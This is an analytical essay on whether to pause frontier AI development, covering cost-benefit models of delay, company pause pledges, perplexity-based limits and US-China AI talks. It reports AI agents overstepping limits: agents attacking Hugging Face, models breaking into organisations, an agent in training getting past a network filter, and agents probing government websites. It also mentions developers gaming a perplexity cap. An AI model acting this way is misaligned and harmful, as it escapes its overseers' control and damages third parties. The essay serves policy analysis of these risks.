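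Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". His model also leaves out the option that matters most here, waiting until AI is safer, though he says waiting might be best. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to the model. In 2025 Houlden found an error in his code, and in the corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

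### What reducing the risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. That is about $1.5 trillion a year for the United States, twice what the four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. The figure can reach 29.5% when they are included, according to *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's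 summary of the results. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

These sums are for spending on safety, but the same limit applies to a halt, which also reduces risk. A halt that removed a 1% risk would be worth up to $100,000 per American, and one that removed only a tenth of that risk would be worth up to $10,000.

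### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the racing model in *Racing to the Precipice*, did much to make people worry about superintelligence. In 2026 he published an argument against delaying it for long. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without the operation.

His simplest calculation considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so that people would live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

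(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The table, from the version posted as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, gives the best delay with no discount for future years.

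| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build the system, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most from studying the system itself.

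He lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, allowing developers to make a sudden, dangerous jump when it ended. Work might move to armed forces or to less cooperative states. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and people would then lose the benefits of AI for good.

The model overstates the deaths caused by waiting. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be about 205 million deaths, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population. With that rate in his formula, the best delay for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of eight months. The true answer is somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still much longer than eight months.

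The advice to pause late also assumes that the danger begins at deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. If a far more capable system escaped during testing, developers would never reach the point where Bostrom wants them to slow down.

### Who counts, and who decides

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose welfare was central to Bostrom's earlier work. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

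One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Another defended Bostrom, saying that most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Bostrom replied that he does not claim this is the right moral view overall, only that it may be part of one. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the result is not a complete case against a halt.

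*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that the risk of extinction makes the ordinary tools of policy analysis unsuitable for AI. But ordinary analysis does not necessarily favour speed. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to guard against catastrophes. They add that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for future generations.

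### When a delay pays

A delay is worth its cost when

Δp × V > B × t,

where Δp is the cut in the probability of catastrophe, V is what a catastrophe would destroy, B is the benefit forgone for each year of delay, and t is the number of years.

This estimate assumes a ten-year halt and values each life at $10 million. If AI would have added one percentage point to growth, each year of delay costs a person $400 a year for the remaining 40 years of life, or $16,000 in total. If AI would also have prevented a tenth of all deaths, each year of delay adds a 0.075% risk of death, which costs another $7,500. If it would have prevented every death, that additional cost is $75,000 instead. To break even, the halt must cut risk by the total loss over ten years divided by $10 million.

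| Benefit delayed | Cost per person for each year of delay | Cut needed, counting people now alive | Cut needed if future people count for nine times as much again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | $16,000 | 1.6 points | 0.16 points |
| Growth and a tenth of deaths | $23,500 | 2.4 points | 0.24 points |
| Growth and all deaths | $91,000 | 9.1 points | 0.91 points |

Suppose a halt would cut the risk in half. If the risk starts at 20%, it falls by 10 points, and the halt is worthwhile in every case. If it starts at 10%, it falls by 5 points, and the halt is worthwhile unless AI would have prevented nearly all deaths and only people now alive count. If it starts at 2%, it falls by 1 point, and the halt is worthwhile only if future people count. Cheating also changes the result. If there were an even chance that a hidden project would defeat the halt, a 5-point cut would shrink to 2.5 points,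 while everyone who obeyed would still give up just as much.

The last column assumes that the delay does not harm future people, because the technology will have arrived before they are born. That is roughly right for medicine, but it understates the harm from lost growth if the economy never catches up. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91% (with γ = 2, and assuming AI brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate). But his model compares adopting AI with never having it, so every later generation loses the longer lives, which would not happen if a halt really ended.

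Some of the inputs are more reliable than others. Governments record deaths, and economists infer the value of a life from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. Nobody knows whether that value still applies when everyone might die at once. The growth rates and the 1,400-year lives are assumptions. Δp is the most uncertain input, because nobody has measured the risk from superintelligence or how fast research would reduce it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, but called any such estimate "necessarily very speculative".

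### Keeping the models that exist

A halt on new models would cost much less than a ban on AI. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and customers could keep finding uses for them. If existing models supplied half of the extra growth during a ten-year halt, the cost of slower growth would fall from $16,000 to $8,000 for each year of delay, and the cut in risk needed to justify it from 1.6 points to 0.8. The share might be higher than half in the first few years, because businesses take time to adopt new tools. It would be lower in a halt that lasted decades, as MIRI's might.

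Medicine could also keep advancing through the draft treaty's medical exemptions and existing systems that help search for drugs. Bostrom accepts that such progress would make waiting less harmful. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than ten years do now. But nobody can promise a breakthrough of that size, and existing models may never produce the cures he expects from superintelligence.

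The draft would require owners to switch off chips that inspectors could not check, which would reduce the saving. Governments could avoid some of that loss by developing better inspection methods before a halt began.

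## Company pledges and talks between the United States and China

The leading AI companies and their home countries, the United States and China, would lose the most from a halt, so they have the strongest reasons to keep racing. Several companies nevertheless called for a slowdown in 2026, and two briefly stopped some of their own work. The two governments also resumed talks about the dangers of AI that year.

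### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

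The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts something like this, since a team in the model takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But if other companies copied the condition, the promise would have very little effect. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead, and when the top two are level, neither has to stop. A voluntary promise is also easy to abandon. In the formula for when obeying is worthwhile, the loss L shrinks to some bad publicity, and a company that rewrites its policy first has not broken it.

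### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work later in the year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* covers OpenAI's September pause.

| Pause | What stopped | What came before it | How it ended |
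|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face breach | After two weeks for most of the work; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Its models had broken into three organisations | After several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other work in which its most capable models use tools | On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot | OpenAI would resume once it was confident in new safeguards |

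The Associated Press instead attributes the September pause to OpenAI's agents having probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

Neither company waited for its rivals to stop first, which counts against the bleakest view of the race. But each paused after an embarrassing incident, and chose for itself what to stop and when to start again. The pauses do not seem to have slowed OpenAI much, since by 22 November it was publishing scores for GPT-6.2 and for an unreleased model beyond it.

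### Proposals to slow down together

In June, Anthropic warned that its model Claude was helping to build its successors faster than expected and called for an option to pause, Tom's Hardware reported. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to a creature that takes a day to say hello. The company called for binding audits of frontier models alongside the essay, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

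By September, Amodei (2026) had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his reasons and his plan. He feared that within six to twelve months, agents acting against their developers' wishes could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

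His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

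On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and none of those promises limits how capable a model may be.

Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn, and its prospectus was more guarded than Amodei's essay. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes the prospectus's warning that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Although lawyers write such documents cautiously, the prospectus is probably the better guide to what the company has committed to, because investors can sue over a false prospectus but not over an essay.

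Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and argues that the size of the danger depends on how carefully people build AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe this because Anthropic's strategy is to set a good example while building superintelligence, which encourages others to build it too.

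### What perplexity measures

Any agreement to slow down needs a way to measure progress. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until researchers had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

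A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much the true next token surprises it. If the model gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

OpenAI tests its models on company code that it keeps out of their training data, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. A lower score means better predictions. The table converts these scores into the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

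| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | What appeared at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects the next window to bring more of them, and warns that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. But he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*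 (2026) adds that he did not say who would verify that a developer had reached the milestone.

### Why companies' scores do not compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total surprise of 190 units. The first company's system cuts the text into 250 tokens and the second's cuts it into 325 shorter ones, so the models' average surprise per token is 190/250 = 0.76 and 190/325 = 0.58. The second model would appear to have broken a limit of 0.70, although it is no better than the first.

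David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit, which is awkward because the proposal comes from Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI's staff quickly replied, correctly, that the scores are easy to adjust. Dividing the total surprise by the text's length in bytes gives both models in the example the same result, about 0.27 bits per byte.

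The companies would also have to test their models on the same text. Microsoft was able to do this because OpenAI let it use the private test set and the two companies divide text in the same way. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819. An inspector could repeat that test for every developer, but the text would have to stay secret, since a company that trained on it would get a misleadingly low score.

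### What a limit on perplexity would miss

The perplexity score describes a base model, before the developer trains it further to reason and use tools. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, though the finished products improved enormously. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes in his essay that written reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity.

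A better score also doesn't always mean a more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better score only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which gives it a log-perplexity of 0.61. Another is right 75% of the time but always 95% confident, and its confident mistakes give it a worse score of 0.79. A developer could exploit this to stay above a limit by making a model's predictions worse in ways that customers would hardly notice.

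In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that if developers only promise not to build models beyond a certain level, they can keep improving their methods, and those improvements accumulate until somebody uses them. He would rather cap compute or delay the release of finished models. A compute cap also becomes outdated as methods improve, as the arithmetic on the draft treaty showed, so a workable agreement might need both kinds of limit.

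Pachocki admits that the published scores also show competitors where OpenAI stands, which could make the race worse if the racing model is right. OpenAI's openness helps outsiders judge the danger, but it would be much more useful with a binding limit.

### Antitrust law and self-interest

Amodei admits that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected safety as a reason to suppress competition. The court might treat an agreement to hold back better AI models the same way.

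A company can publish its scores or admit outside evaluators without making an agreement with a rival, so those steps carry much less antitrust risk than an agreement on limits. Congress could exempt such an agreement from antitrust law. The administration could also sponsor one under the Defense Production Act, which shielded companies that coordinated medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but Trump would have to support it.

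Critics suspect that the leading AI companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares when the paper was written, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

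Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its form. Pachocki's proposal would set the same ceiling for everyone. If it were 0.70, OpenAI would have to stop there and Microsoft, now about 0.06 behind, could catch up. Amodei speaks of limits on the rate of progress. If every company could improve its score by at most 0.02 a year, Microsoft would stay 0.06 behind while the agreement lasted. So the charge that the leaders are protecting themselves applies much more to a speed limit than to a common ceiling. A ceiling could also let China catch up, which would give China a reason to prefer one and an American government that wants to stay ahead a reason to refuse it.

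### A dialogue and an incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

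Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the US government. But the US government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The channel would work better if both countries required developers to report an escape immediately.

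Trump said that even with the agreement, the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said the country was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. He put the lead at a year or more, about twice ChinaTalk's estimate.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later the US government announced the rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

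Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites both accounts. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official summary mentioned chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

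In November 2024 Joe Biden, the previous American president, agreed with Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but it has no written text that either government could use to hold the other to it.

### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei asked China to cooperate on pacing and Washington to keep China behind. His demands, as listed in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), include a ban on sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and action against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad.

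China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. It wants countries to develop the technology openly and inclusively, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The state-run newspaper Global Times said the essay was full of measures to contain China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Asia Society analyst Lizzi Lee, who asks what cooperation would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to chips.

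Beijing's complaint has some force, even though it has an obvious interest in presenting every limit as containment. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would also have required the weaker side to accept controls while the stronger kept its advantage, and Moscow refused. Amodei can answer that democracies would be reckless to slow down if China might overtake them. The two positions could be reconciled only if both countries accepted the same ceiling and the United States relaxed its chip controls in return for inspection, which no American official has offered.

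### China's own rules

The Chinese government regulates AI strictly at home. Under rules in force since 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the public may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and the chatbot's answers must respect "core socialist values". New rules on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some custom agents because of them. If Beijing decided to stop a product, China's largest companies would probably obey.

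These rules mainly govern what the public sees. The 2023 rules exempt research a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a dangerous model being tested in a laboratory. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian article that draws on Bloomberg, says Beijing treats domestic security and the international AI race as separate matters and will not accept outside limits on development.

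### Diplomacy that might lead somewhere

Sceptics can fairly say that neither government has given anything up. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China rejected a slowdown outright. Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have also failed when they were needed. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

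But arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union began in much the same way. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The ban was possible partly because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, by which time the Soviet arsenal had roughly tripled.

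This history is encouraging if there is time for slow progress. But if monitoring AI could become impossible within a few years, as Miotti fears, nine years between a hotline and the first limit would be far too long. Many talks also end without an agreement. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin to discuss nuclear weapons, and analysts expected no major agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

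On balance, the talks look like progress, but more on crisis management than on limits. MIRI's list of gradual steps also includes a communication channel, followed by exchanges of information and advance notice of large training runs. Bessent's plan to share testing methods would be a small step in that direction. A written promise to announce large runs would be a better sign, because keeping it would require each government to give up some secrecy.
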